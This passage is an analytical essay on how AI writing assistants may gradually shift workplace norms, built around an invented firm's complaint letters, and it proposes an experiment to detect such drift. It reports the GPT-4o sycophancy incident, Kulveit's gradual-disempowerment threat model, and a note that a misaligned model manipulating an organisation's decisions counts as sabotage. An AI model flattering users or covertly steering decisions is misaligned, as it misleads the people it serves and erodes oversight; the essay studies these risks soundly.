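Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. If AI replaces people in most of that work, including artistic creation and even companionship, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI seeks power. Culture could drift away from what people want, and the change would spread to politics and the economy, which in turn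 shape culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might even lead to human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because the pressures in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people, for instance, could spend some of the profit on getting the public to accept it. Kulveit and colleagues also think that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough, because competition would still push organisations to hand over more decisions to AI.

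The argument's main weakness is that it includes no measure of how strong its mechanisms are. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if all of them continue for a long time without people successfully resisting, and if AI replaces people across nearly all of society's work. That goes far beyond an assistant that drafts letters. At the invented firm, employees still decide what to send, and customers can still complain or leave.

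## What sets the direction of the influence

Templates, habits and feedback loops can spread candour through a workforce as easily as evasion. Which one spreads at the invented firm depends on what the assistant writes in its drafts. Several groups of people help decide what it writes, and most of them don't know the firm exists.

### Where an assistant's leanings come from

A language model gets its first leanings from its training text, because its output tends to resemble what people usually write. If most published replies to complaints express regret for the inconvenience without saying whose fault it was, the model's replies will tend to do the same. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) suggest in *The importance of AI character* that training text may also steer models towards a small number of characters. By AI character they mean an AI system's stable dispositions, such as how honest, deferential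 or cautious it is by default.

The developer then uses human ratings to adjust the model. A rater can easily tell whether a letter sounds polite, but usually can't tell whether the firm was at fault. Ratings may therefore favour a polite letter over an accurate one.

Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the document's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to create artificial training examples and to rank possible answers. Professor Yuval Shany criticises how little else outsiders know about the process, in an article that appears in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

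Training a model on one rule can change its behaviour in situations the rule doesn't cover. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic gives the example of teaching Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might generalise from the rule and become an assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. If so, a rule a developer wrote for medical questions could conceivably make a letter the model drafts about a late parcel more defensive.

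The operator's standing instructions and the employee's request then adjust the tendencies a model learned in training. For example, "Write a firm reply to this rude customer" may produce a different account of the same delay than "Write a fair reply to this customer."

| Source of a leaning | Who controls it | Whom a change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, by choosing the text | Everyone who uses the new model |
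| Human ratings | The developer and the people who rate answers | Everyone who uses the new model |
| Written principles | The developer | Everyone who uses the new model |
| Standing instructions | The operator | Everyone at the firm, from the next draft |
| The request | The employee | One draft or conversation |

### One line in the standing instructions

If each of the invented firm's 200 employees asks the assistant for 20 drafts a day, it writes 4,000 drafts a day, or a million over 250 working days. After one expensive claim, a manager adds a line to the assistant's instructions: "Do not accept responsibility before we have investigated."

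If the records already show that the firm was at fault in 30% of complaints, and the assistant used to admit fault in those cases, the new line removes the admission from 1,200 drafts a day. The manager was thinking of large claims, but the line also applies to a complaint about a missing £4 phone case.

Without the assistant, the manager would have had to persuade 200 people. Some would have asked why, and others would have kept admitting obvious mistakes. Anthropic makes a similar point in its constitution, where it says that people who seize political power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove that check. The stakes in a complaints department are much lower, but an assistant also removes many small opportunities to refuse there.

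Deleting the line would change the next morning's drafts, but not the templates staff had already saved or what newcomers had learned from them.

The effect on the firm's culture depends on what the culture was like before. Jago and Fast (2024), in *Reinforcement, Erosion, and Infusion*, argue that algorithms can reinforce parts of an organisation's culture, erode them, or help introduce something new. The manager's line reinforces existing practice in a firm that already investigates everything, but erodes it at the invented firm, where average support for admitting faults at once is 80. Managers could also use the instructions to introduce a practice, for example by having every draft include what the firm will do differently next time.

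### A change that reached every user at once

A change in training altered an AI's character for a far larger group. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

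In an account published that May, OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released it.

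OpenAI had already published principles against sycophancy in its models, but these had not been enough to prevent it. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have received more flattering answers without changing anything itself. Three days is probably too short to change a workplace norm, but OpenAI acted quickly because the flattery was obvious. A milder change might have lasted for months.

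### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as it stood in June 2026, says that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking. It wants to avoid excessive dependence on AI and "a homogenization of views".

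People rely on doctors and encyclopedias without checking every fact. Anthropic's constitution treats this dependence as healthy when the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became unreliable.

These principles fit office drafting less well than they fit conversation. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, not a persuasive essay a user asks it to write. A letter Claude drafts for an employee to send is probably not Claude's own assertion either. If so, how candid the letter should be depends on Anthropic's principles about avoiding harm, and one vague apology does little obvious harm.

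In the October 2025 version of its published principles, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI pledged not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is built around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy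 and in practice.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture. If models do adapt in this way, firms' letters might grow alike more slowly. OpenAI has kept objectivity as a firmer default. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what someone seems to want to hear.

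OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone may change with the context, but a different stance on the facts should require an explicit instruction, so that people can see the change. Tone and fact are hard to separate in a reply to a complaint, because leaving out whose fault a delay was makes the letter smoother but also withholds a fact.

### Whether models comply over many conversations

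OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. In March 2026 it released tests for an earlier version of the document, which use a small number of example scenarios to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. Newer models complied more often than older ones, though OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by recent rules.

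Tests like these can show whether a model gives an acceptable answer in a given scenario, but they are much less suited to showing whether thousands of acceptable answers lean the same way. Suppose an assistant repeatedly compares two reasonable policies and puts the same one first 60% of the time. No single answer breaks a rule, but in 1,000 answers an even-handed assistant would put that policy first about 500 times, give or take about 16, so a count of 600 would be clear evidence of a slant.

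Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its principles on autonomy and homogenisation hold across many conversations with the same people. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations came closest in scale, but it rated each conversation separately.

### Following the organisation's wishes

The developers' documents leave room for disagreement about what an assistant at work should do. One view is that it should do what the organisation wants, because the firm is answerable for its letters and its managers know things that a developer can't, such as that the courier's tracking data are wrong this month. OpenAI adds an argument about its own power, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

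Obedient assistants could also preserve variety, because a thousand firms with different policies would receive different drafts. If the assistants instead followed their developer's idea of a good apology, that one idea would shape the drafts at every firm.

Organisations often have no preference for an AI to follow. MacAskill and Davidson point out that people often give an AI a task without fully specifying their goals and would accept many ways of doing it. Most small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy even on how staff could use AI, so probably few had decided how candid its drafts should be. When an organisation hasn't decided, even an obedient assistant falls back on its default, which becomes the organisation's policy in practice.

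OpenAI's notion of faithfulness partly addresses this. Under it, the model should work out what people want and value, and use judgement where that is unclear. In an example that Infobae describes, a model comparing job offers may take into account that the user once asked for predictable hours, as long as it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it. The invented firm's assistant could likewise add a note above a draft: "This does not admit fault, because your instructions say to investigate first." An employee who knows the investigation is over would then know what to change.

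People within an organisation also want different things. An assistant that follows its standing instructions writes every letter the way the manager who wrote them prefers, even though some employees favour candour. Managers are entitled to set policy, but employees who write their own letters have more chances to notice a bad policy and argue about it.

### Protecting independent judgement

Others want the assistant to keep its views to itself and help people reach their own. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people who face increasingly complex choices without help lose the ability to act effectively. But if they let AI systems frame those choices, they may stop governing themselves and live by what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes an AI that asks questions and supports open-ended inquiry, much as Socrates did in conversation.

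Koralus thinks people find the truth through decentralised learning, in which many individuals test ideas and adapt. He fears that large-scale steering by AI would hinder this, even if it was meant to improve people's welfare. March's model gives that fear some support, since the simulated organisation learned less when its members conformed too quickly.

At the invented firm, such an assistant might ask, "Do the records show who caused the delay?" before writing anything. *AI for decision advice*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes something similar for important decisions. Its author wrote out the advice he hoped AI would give in several scenarios and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often started a detailed analysis without enough context to make it useful. He wanted them to ask more often whether the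 person was approaching the decision in the right way. He judged a few answers himself and did not run a controlled test.

If answering a question added 20 seconds to each of the firm's 4,000 daily drafts, staff would spend about 22 more hours a day on them, roughly the work of three full-time employees. They might also start clicking through the question without thinking. The assistant could reasonably ask only when the records conflict, or ask the team leaders once a month whether the policy still makes sense.

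An AI system can also hold back too much. Anthropic describes deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", and it wants Claude to say when something is false. If an employee wrongly believes that the law forbids an apology, Claude should correct them rather than present both sides. Restraint makes more sense for contested judgements, such as how open a company should be with a customer while the facts are uncertain.

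An operator can also turn off some of this protection. Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a company that runs debate practice may ask for one-sided material. An employer who wanted one-sided training notes might claim the same permission, although Anthropic does not let operators use deceptive tactics that could harm users.

### Actively favouring good outcomes

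Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI should sometimes help people other than its user without being asked. It compares this to a city planner who raises a flood risk outside her brief. Refusing harmful requests prevents some damage, but a good employee does more. As AI systems take on more decisions, small acts like this could add up to a large benefit.

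For example, the invented firm's assistant might notice that twelve customers had reported the same charger overheating in one week. An assistant that only followed requests would just reply to each customer, while a good citizen would also suggest telling whoever is responsible for product safety.

One objection is that this gives AI companies too much influence, since they would decide what counts as good. Forethought answers that the aims should be uncontroversial, and that companies should publish them and let others verify them. The aim in the charger example is clearly uncontroversial. Candour is harder, because people agree on "be honest with customers" in general, but staff disagree about whether honesty requires an admission before anyone has checked the facts. An assistant that favoured early admissions because they were good for society would be settling that dispute for the firm.

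Another objection is that an AI with goals for society might seek power to achieve them. Forethought would reduce this risk by training limited habits, such as pointing out a serious danger, instead of broad goals, and by ranking those habits below honesty and human control. It accepts that these limits would also reduce the benefit.

Forethought also concedes that a model's social aims could make oversight harder. If the model repeatedly nudges managers towards one choice, people may be unable to tell whether it is malfunctioning or following those aims. Forethought proposes a rule against influencing decisions without openly saying so and explaining why. The rule would allow a visible note about the charger but not a hidden preference in the wording of the letters.

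### Would market pressure decide the matter?

All three views assume that developers have a real choice about an AI's character. MacAskill and Davidson, who argue that AI character will have large effects but don't say which character is best, consider the objection that developers may not have this choice. Competition could force companies to build whatever pleases customers, which might mean maximum helpfulness and some flattery, or companies might let each customer choose a character. Either way, people's instructions would override much of whatever influence developers still had over that character, and a determined user could rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.

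MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the range, and give four reasons why it leaves developers some choice:

- **Loose constraints:** Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ and still compete. Few companies lead the field, and users often have no firm view of how a task should go.
- **Cheap improvements:** some changes could benefit society a great deal while costing a company almost nothing in sales, especially in rare situations or where users hardly care.
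- **Path dependence:** people's expectations of AI depend on the systems they have already used. If they get used to assistants with ethical commitments, they may object to one without any, and the reverse could also happen.
- **Later political pressure:** governments will make demands once AI is powerful enough to threaten them, and agreeing on acceptable behaviour in advance could make that less chaotic.

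The argument that suppliers can make some improvements without losing many customers is most convincing for office software. Few firms would change supplier because an AI system's drafts stated the cause of a delay when the records showed it. Visible differences between products are weaker evidence that companies are free to choose their systems' character, because *IssueBench* found strikingly similar biases across models on most of the political issues it covered. Companies may have that freedom and still build similar systems.

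MacAskill and Davidson also claim that modest effects could become enormous across hundreds of millions of interactions. For that to happen, the effects must point in the same direction and last. The follow-up studies on persuasion suggest that most of an effect fades within a year unless something renews it. Daily drafts might renew it, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Can a default be neutral?

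A draft about a delay has to either say whose fault it was or leave that out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general argument of this kind, that nudges, which change what people choose without removing any options, are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus examines this using pension plans, where an employer can enrol staff unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them choose before they continue. The first two favour an outcome, and the third forces staff to spend time on the question.

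The invented firm has the same options. Its drafts can include an admission of the fault, a promise to investigate, or a gap that the employee must fill.

Koralus thinks Sunstein claims too much, because many choices come out much the same whatever the wording. He cites research in which a well-known framing effect weakened as traders gained experience. He also distinguishes designed defaults from unplanned ones. Many old cities have a street layout that nobody planned, and calling it urban planning adds nothing. An evasive phrase that the assistant picked up from old letters is similar, since nobody chose it to influence staff.

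This distinction matters for blame, but it matters less once managers learn that the drafts score 50 and staff score 80, because leaving the drafts unchanged is then also a decision.

Varying the drafts at random would not make them neutral. If half admitted fault at once (a score of 100) and half promised an investigation (a score of 0), the average would still be 50, and customers with identical complaints would get different answers. If four in five drafts admitted fault, the average would match the staff's 80, but this would reinforce the existing culture, which is also an influence, and a bad one if the culture is mistaken. It is easier for the firm to make its default visible than to avoid having one. Its managers can choose the wording openly, give their reasons and let the facts of a case override it.

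### Influence without a deceptive message

Anthropic describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Its definition of deception covers selective emphasis as well as false statements. A promise to look into a complaint is neither manipulative nor deceptive if the firm does look into it. But an employee who reads a thousand such promises may conclude that her firm is rarely clearly at fault, even though nobody has told her so and it may be untrue.

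In Claude's constitution, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy, because many people send it similar messages. People can judge an assistant's drafts the same way, by asking whether the pattern across them is defensible. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign of manipulation if the influencer would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence, or expects the other person to be upset on learning of it, and this test applies to patterns too.

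Suppose two firms send identical letters. At the first, managers tell staff that drafts will promise an investigation until the courier repairs its tracking system, and they invite objections. At the second, managers want staff to stop thinking of refunds as normal, but don't tell them this. Only the second firm is manipulating its employees, though nobody could tell from the letters. Developers also consider whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could deliberately manipulate an organisation's decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a form of sabotage.

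The warning sign is less reliable when influence is slow. An employee whose support for admitting faults has already fallen from 80 to 50 may not be upset to learn how the drafts changed her mind, because she now agrees with them. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. It would be fairer to ask staff before the drafts change, and to ask people who have not used them, such as new recruits and customers.

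## Evidence from workplaces, and how to detect and limit a slow shift

Employers have tested AI assistants with thousands of their own staff, mostly to find out whether the software saves time. Researchers interested in norms have relied on interviews and surveys, and no one appears to have run a field experiment that measured what employees expect of one another before and after an assistant arrived. The existing studies still suggest which parts of working life change first, and why a change in norms would be easy to miss.

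### Experiments in working firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. Using Copilot in at least half of the weeks cut time spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. The average saving across everyone who received it, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours a week.

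Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that coordination may explain the difference, because people can change how they handle their own inboxes but have to agree on new norms with colleagues before meetings get shorter. If that is right, individual habits changed within the first month, but shared norms did not change over six months.

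However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting changes in norms. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, and even in the teams with the most access, an average of 37% of close colleagues had it. The researchers also compared workers within the same firm, so they would have missed a new norm that spread to everyone, because it would have affected both groups. They recorded how long people spent on their work but not what they wrote.

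An average of zero can also result from increases at some firms and decreases at others. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. Some of those results would occur by chance in a comparison of dozens of firms, so they don't establish that Copilot changed meeting time at any firm.

The content of people's work did change in an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 employees to spend a day developing new products for their own business units, either alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it.

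Among people working alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. A firm might welcome that, since each employee could draw on the other department's knowledge and the more balanced proposals were no worse. But a department's specialism also helps its members disagree usefully with others, and a manager reading the AI-assisted proposals could no longer tell which department had written them.

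The result describes the work people handed in, not their beliefs. Nobody tested the same employees a month later without AI, so a chemist who wrote a market-focused proposal that day may have gone back to thinking like a chemist the next day.

### An AI agent in team chats

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google came closer to observing norms. For five months, more than 20 teams at the company had an AI agent in their group chats and shared documents. It could post, file bug reports and message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

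Some of the agent's messages were about how colleagues should treat each other. When an engineering lead told it in a team-wide channel to "stop talking", it privately asked him to give such criticism in private. He was impressed and shared the exchange, and another participant thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour. When it objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke, a participant was "freaked" out. It also interrupted lively debates to suggest a meeting, so people had to awkwardly decline to meet a colleague even though neither of them had proposed it.

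The agent also treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. One participant said it cited old or speculative notes as if they were "the law of the land". The late-delivery template stayed in use at the invented firm for the same reason.

People adapted to the agent as well. Some teams moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels it couldn't read, and others gave it a name and a personality. These are norms about using AI, and people were still arguing over them at the time of the interviews. The interviews can't show whether the agent changed how colleagues dealt with each other when it was absent, because the study had no comparison teams and 8 of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less.

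### What employees report about their culture

Surveys reach far more people. *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture*, by Meinen and Mulherin, reports results from the polling company's survey of the American workforce for the first quarter of 2026.

| Over the past year, workplace culture has | Employer has adopted AI | Employer has not adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 24% | About 20% |
| Stayed the same | 51% | 59% |
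| Worsened | 25% | About 20% |

AI adoption is therefore associated with slightly more change in both directions. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* describes what appears to be the same survey, conducted in February 2026, in which 41% of 23,717 employees said their organisation had adopted AI. The first column would then represent nearly 10,000 people, so the difference is probably not due to sampling error.

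Even a large sample can't establish that AI changed a firm's culture, because firms that adopt AI may be the ones already reorganising, hiring or cutting jobs, and any of these can change a culture. Among employees at AI-adopting firms who said their culture was changing, 46% held technology at least somewhat responsible. This is an opinion about the cause, since employees can't know what their workplace would have been like that year without AI. Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported the team's use of AI, 31% saw the culture improve, compared with 21% of other employees. Those managers may simply be better managers, which could explain the difference.

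The question also doesn't specify which norm changed. If candour declined at the invented firm, an employee who disliked admitting faults could report an improvement while her neighbour reported a decline. People are also likely to report a slow, shared shift as no change, because someone whose view has moved from 80 to 50 along with everyone else's has no colleague still at 80 to remind her of her old view.

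By May 2026, only 14% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, according to Gallup. Most of these organisations have therefore probably not had a rapid overhaul of working life that employees noticed, but the figure provides little evidence about changes that nobody notices.

### Resistance to AI

Opposition to AI can offset whatever influence the drafts have. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker measured one form of it in six studies, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* reports that people acting as supervisors could either accept an employee's account of how long a task had taken or ask for proof. They trusted 68% of employees who had done the work themselves and 24% of those who had used AI.

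The way trust was measured partly explains the size of that gap. A supervisor who knows that AI can write a social media post in seconds has good reason to question an employee's claim that it took two hours, even if she thinks the employee is generally honest. But lower trust was also associated with lower ratings of performance and suitability for promotion. In a separate study, academics trusted graduate students less the more broadly the students used AI.

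The loss of trust depended heavily on company policy. Trust fell about as much when a firm had no AI policy as when it banned AI, according to HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026). The loss was smaller when the firm encouraged AI use. HealthDay reports that some loss remained, while People Matters reports that it was no longer statistically significant. These can both be true if the remaining loss was small.

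Employees also judge managers by how much they use AI to write. HR Dive reports that in Cardon and Coman's survey, more than 80% considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped a little with a message, but only 40% to 52% did when it had helped a lot. Raconteur's *AI is eroding leadership credibility* reports another survey, in which 33% said AI-generated communication damages leaders' credibility and 13% said it helps.

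A firm could ban AI-written messages to cut off one route by which an assistant's wording reaches staff, but managers would find it hard to tell whether the ban was working. Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* describes workers who hide their AI use, and one whose promotion stalled after he disclosed it. If people keep using AI under a ban but stop saying so, the drafts will still influence the organisation, and staff will lose the chance to discuss them.

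Employees can also face pressure to follow an AI's advice. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes research on employees who lose out for overriding an AI even when they know better. An employee at the invented firm might then face criticism both for using the assistant and for rewriting its drafts. Distrust of people who use AI therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone resists what the AI writes.

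### A study that could detect a slow shift

Time records and opinion surveys cannot show whether an assistant changes a firm's norms, so a firm would need an experiment designed to measure them. Suppose the invented firm has not yet introduced the assistant, and its 200 employees work in 20 teams of ten. Researchers prepare two versions of the assistant's standing instructions. Drafts from the cautious version promise to investigate and score 50 for admitting faults at once, while drafts from the candid version state the fault whenever the records show it and score 90.

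| Period | What happens | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before rollout | Nobody has the assistant, and staff take two surveys | Where opinion and expectations start, and how much they drift anyway |
| Months 1 to 10 | Four teams start every two months in random order, two with each version | How teams with an assistant differ from teams still waiting |
| Months 11 to 22 | All teams use the assistant | How the two versions' effects develop over a year |
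| Months 23 and 24 | Half of the teams, chosen at random, lose the assistant | What remains without it |

Every three months, staff would say how far they support admitting faults at once, how many of their colleagues admit faults at once, and what those colleagues think people ought to do. The last two answers are needed to identify a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Staff would also answer a few invented complaints without AI, and readers who didn't know which version a team used would score the replies. A permutation test like the one Riedl and colleagues used could then show whether those replies contained more words from the team's own version than from the other.

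The comparison between versions matters most because it separates the effect of the drafts' content from the effects of the software's speed and novelty. Comparing teams with and without an assistant would mix these effects.

Researchers already routinely assign instructions to AI systems at random on a small scale. Becker, de Jong and colleagues present a free tool for this in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*. In one of their experiments, 172 people spent up to seven minutes writing a post for an AI "leader" that used either charismatic or plain language. A firm could assign instructions at random for two years by changing a few lines in its own system.

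The withdrawal stage would help researchers distinguish the tool's output from a change in staff. If replies return to their old level within days, the assistant was supplying the caution and staff had not adopted it. If replies stay cautious, staff may have changed their habits or expectations, or they may be copying templates the assistant left behind, so researchers would also need to check for those templates. Hümmer and colleagues cite a precedent for a lasting effect on skill, an observational study of clinicians who had used AI to find polyps during colonoscopies and whose performance without it had fallen within six months.

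Employees should know that the versions differ and agree to take part. Knowing this might make them more alert, but general warnings did little to protect people who wrote with opinionated autocomplete from its influence, so the effect on the experiment's results may be small. The firm would also have to consider customers, since two people with the same complaint could receive different letters.

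### Other explanations for a change

Random assignment deals with self-selection, which would otherwise be a serious problem. In the Copilot experiment, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, even though all 66 firms had volunteered. If the invented firm let teams choose a version, cautious teams would probably choose cautious drafts. Researchers should also keep all employees in their assigned groups, however little they use the assistant, because comparing heavy users with light ones would reintroduce self-selection.

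Staff turnover can move an average without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 40 employees who average 100 leave and 40 newcomers who average 60 replace them. The firm's average falls from 80 to 72. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for persuasion by following individuals and by reporting results separately for people who stayed, left and joined. The departures still matter, because candid employees may have left because of the drafts, and their leaving can change the culture too.

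A new head of customer service would affect both groups, so she should not create a difference between them. A new team leader affects only one team, but with ten teams in each group, two or three such changes could be mistaken for an effect of the drafts. Researchers can record these changes but not prevent them.

A firm that only compares survey results from before and after it introduced an assistant could blame the assistant for a wider trend that began earlier. Engagement at work in the United States, for example, has fallen since 2020, most sharply among younger workers, hybrid workers and managers, and Gallup notes that these groups are among those now adapting to AI. Comparison with the teams still waiting for the assistant guards against this mistake, provided they really are without AI. In the Copilot experiment, some workers in the comparison group obtained licences anyway, and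 others could use ChatGPT. The vendor may also update the model during the study, which is a reason to use one version throughout, or at least to score a fresh sample of drafts every month.

### Why the number of teams matters most

Teammates share a leader, customers and lunch breaks, so their survey answers resemble each other. Surveying a tenth member of a team therefore adds less information than surveying the first member of another team. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in answers that lies between teams.

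With k teams in each group and m people in each team, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √( 2σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / k )

where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings. Adding people to each team shrinks only the second term in the square brackets. Adding teams shrinks everything. The table uses the earlier standard deviation of 15 points and assumes that ρ is 0.1.

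| Teams in total | People per team | Total staff | Equivalent number of unconnected people | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | 6.2 points |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 421 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 2.6 points |

Increasing the size of 20 teams from 10 to 100 people each lowers the smallest detectable shift by only 2 points. Dividing the same 2,000 people into 200 teams of 10 could reveal a shift less than half as large.

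The figures depend heavily on ρ, which nobody seems to have measured for norms of this kind. It could be high, since Dillon and colleagues found that the firm someone worked for explained 26% of the variation in how often people used Copilot. If ρ were 0.25 at the invented firm, the figure in the first row would rise from 8.2 points to 10.7. ρ may also grow during the study if colleagues' views converge because they share an assistant and talk to each other. Each team would then provide less independent information, so the shift would become harder to measure as it spreads.

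In the earlier calculation with a shrinking gap, a cautious assistant eventually moved opinion by 15.8 points when retention was high and by 4.7 points when it was low. With 20 teams, a simple comparison against teams without the assistant would detect the larger shift but probably miss the smaller one.

The design above improves on this in two ways. The candid version pulls opinion up while the cautious one pulls it down, which widens the smaller difference from 4.7 points to 6.3. The surveys before rollout also let researchers adjust for where each team started. If teams' averages before and after rollout correlate at 0.7, this adjustment lowers the threshold from 8.2 points to 5.8. With both improvements, even the weaker effect is just large enough to detect.

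Contact between teams could undo that gain. If a quarter of the text that staff read came from the other version, through shared templates or forwarded letters, the difference would halve to 3.1 points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 70 teams of ten, or between three and four firms of this size. Where teams share everything, researchers would have to randomly assign whole offices or firms and treat each one as a single unit in the analysis.

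### Limiting a shift, and what it costs

A firm can take precautions without waiting two years for proof. But it needs to compare their costs, because no trial of the commonly suggested precautions has measured their effect on norms.

**Reviewing the default instructions** is probably the most useful check for the time it takes. Suppose two people score the same 100 of the assistant's drafts every quarter, each spending three minutes per draft. That takes ten hours in total. If individual drafts vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average will be accurate to within about 4 points, which is easily enough to notice that the drafts score 50 when the staff score 80. Managers can then decide whether they want that gap, and if they change an instruction, it takes effect with the next draft. The case for this review is based on how the software works, not on an experiment. Changing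 the instructions also doesn't alter old templates, so somebody has to review those as well.

**Forming a view before consulting the AI** is less well supported than its popularity suggests. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered before seeing the program's answer, but they still picked up its bias from earlier rounds. Structured procedures can also backfire. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a field experiment with 388 employees at the clothing company Gap Inc., in which a procedure for drafting together with AI was associated with lower document quality.

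Answering first does leave a record that managers can use to detect drift. If staff at the invented firm wrote down their own view on one complaint in twenty before opening the draft, managers could check whether those views moved towards the drafts over the months. At 30 seconds per complaint, this would take the whole firm 100 minutes a day.

**Using several models** should help most when their errors differ. In *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025), a team of engineering students gave four models the same prompt and reviewed the answers together. This is a good way to catch an invented fact, but it is less promising against a shared slant, because the models in *IssueBench* had similar biases. If all four models' replies included a promise to look into the matter, the phrase would seem more normal. Paying for and reading four answers to every complaint would also be excessive, so the method suits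 occasional decisions such as a new refund policy.

**Labelling AI-written policy** takes almost no effort, and readers need the help. Cardon says in an article from USC Marshall that people in earlier research struggled to distinguish AI text from human text. His own participants could judge the difference because the researchers pointed out the AI passages. But a label may make readers discount a sound policy along with a bad one, and staff who expect to lose their manager's trust have a reason to leave it off. A firm that wants honest labels should probably say openly that it approves of AI use.

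On a label, "Written with AI" is also less useful than the reason for the rule and a date for reviewing it. The late-delivery template had neither of these, and they would help readers regardless of who wrote the text.

**Keeping human discussion for contested decisions** has some support from the Procter & Gamble experiment. Participants produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people who had AI and the 20% expected from a random pick. The ideas chosen by people with AI were still better, because all of their ideas were better. This suggests using AI to widen the options and then choosing without it, though Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test that combination.

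People who discuss a question together may still not judge it independently. Some of the participants with AI also worked in pairs, and colleagues who have consulted the same assistant may just repeat its answer to each other. The invented firm's team leaders could each write down, without AI, how they would answer a disputed complaint before comparing answers. A one-hour session each month would take six hours of their time in total, compared with 200 hours for a meeting of the whole staff. They would also need to invite a few newcomers and long-serving employees, since six people who have approved the same drafts for a year may no longer disagree.
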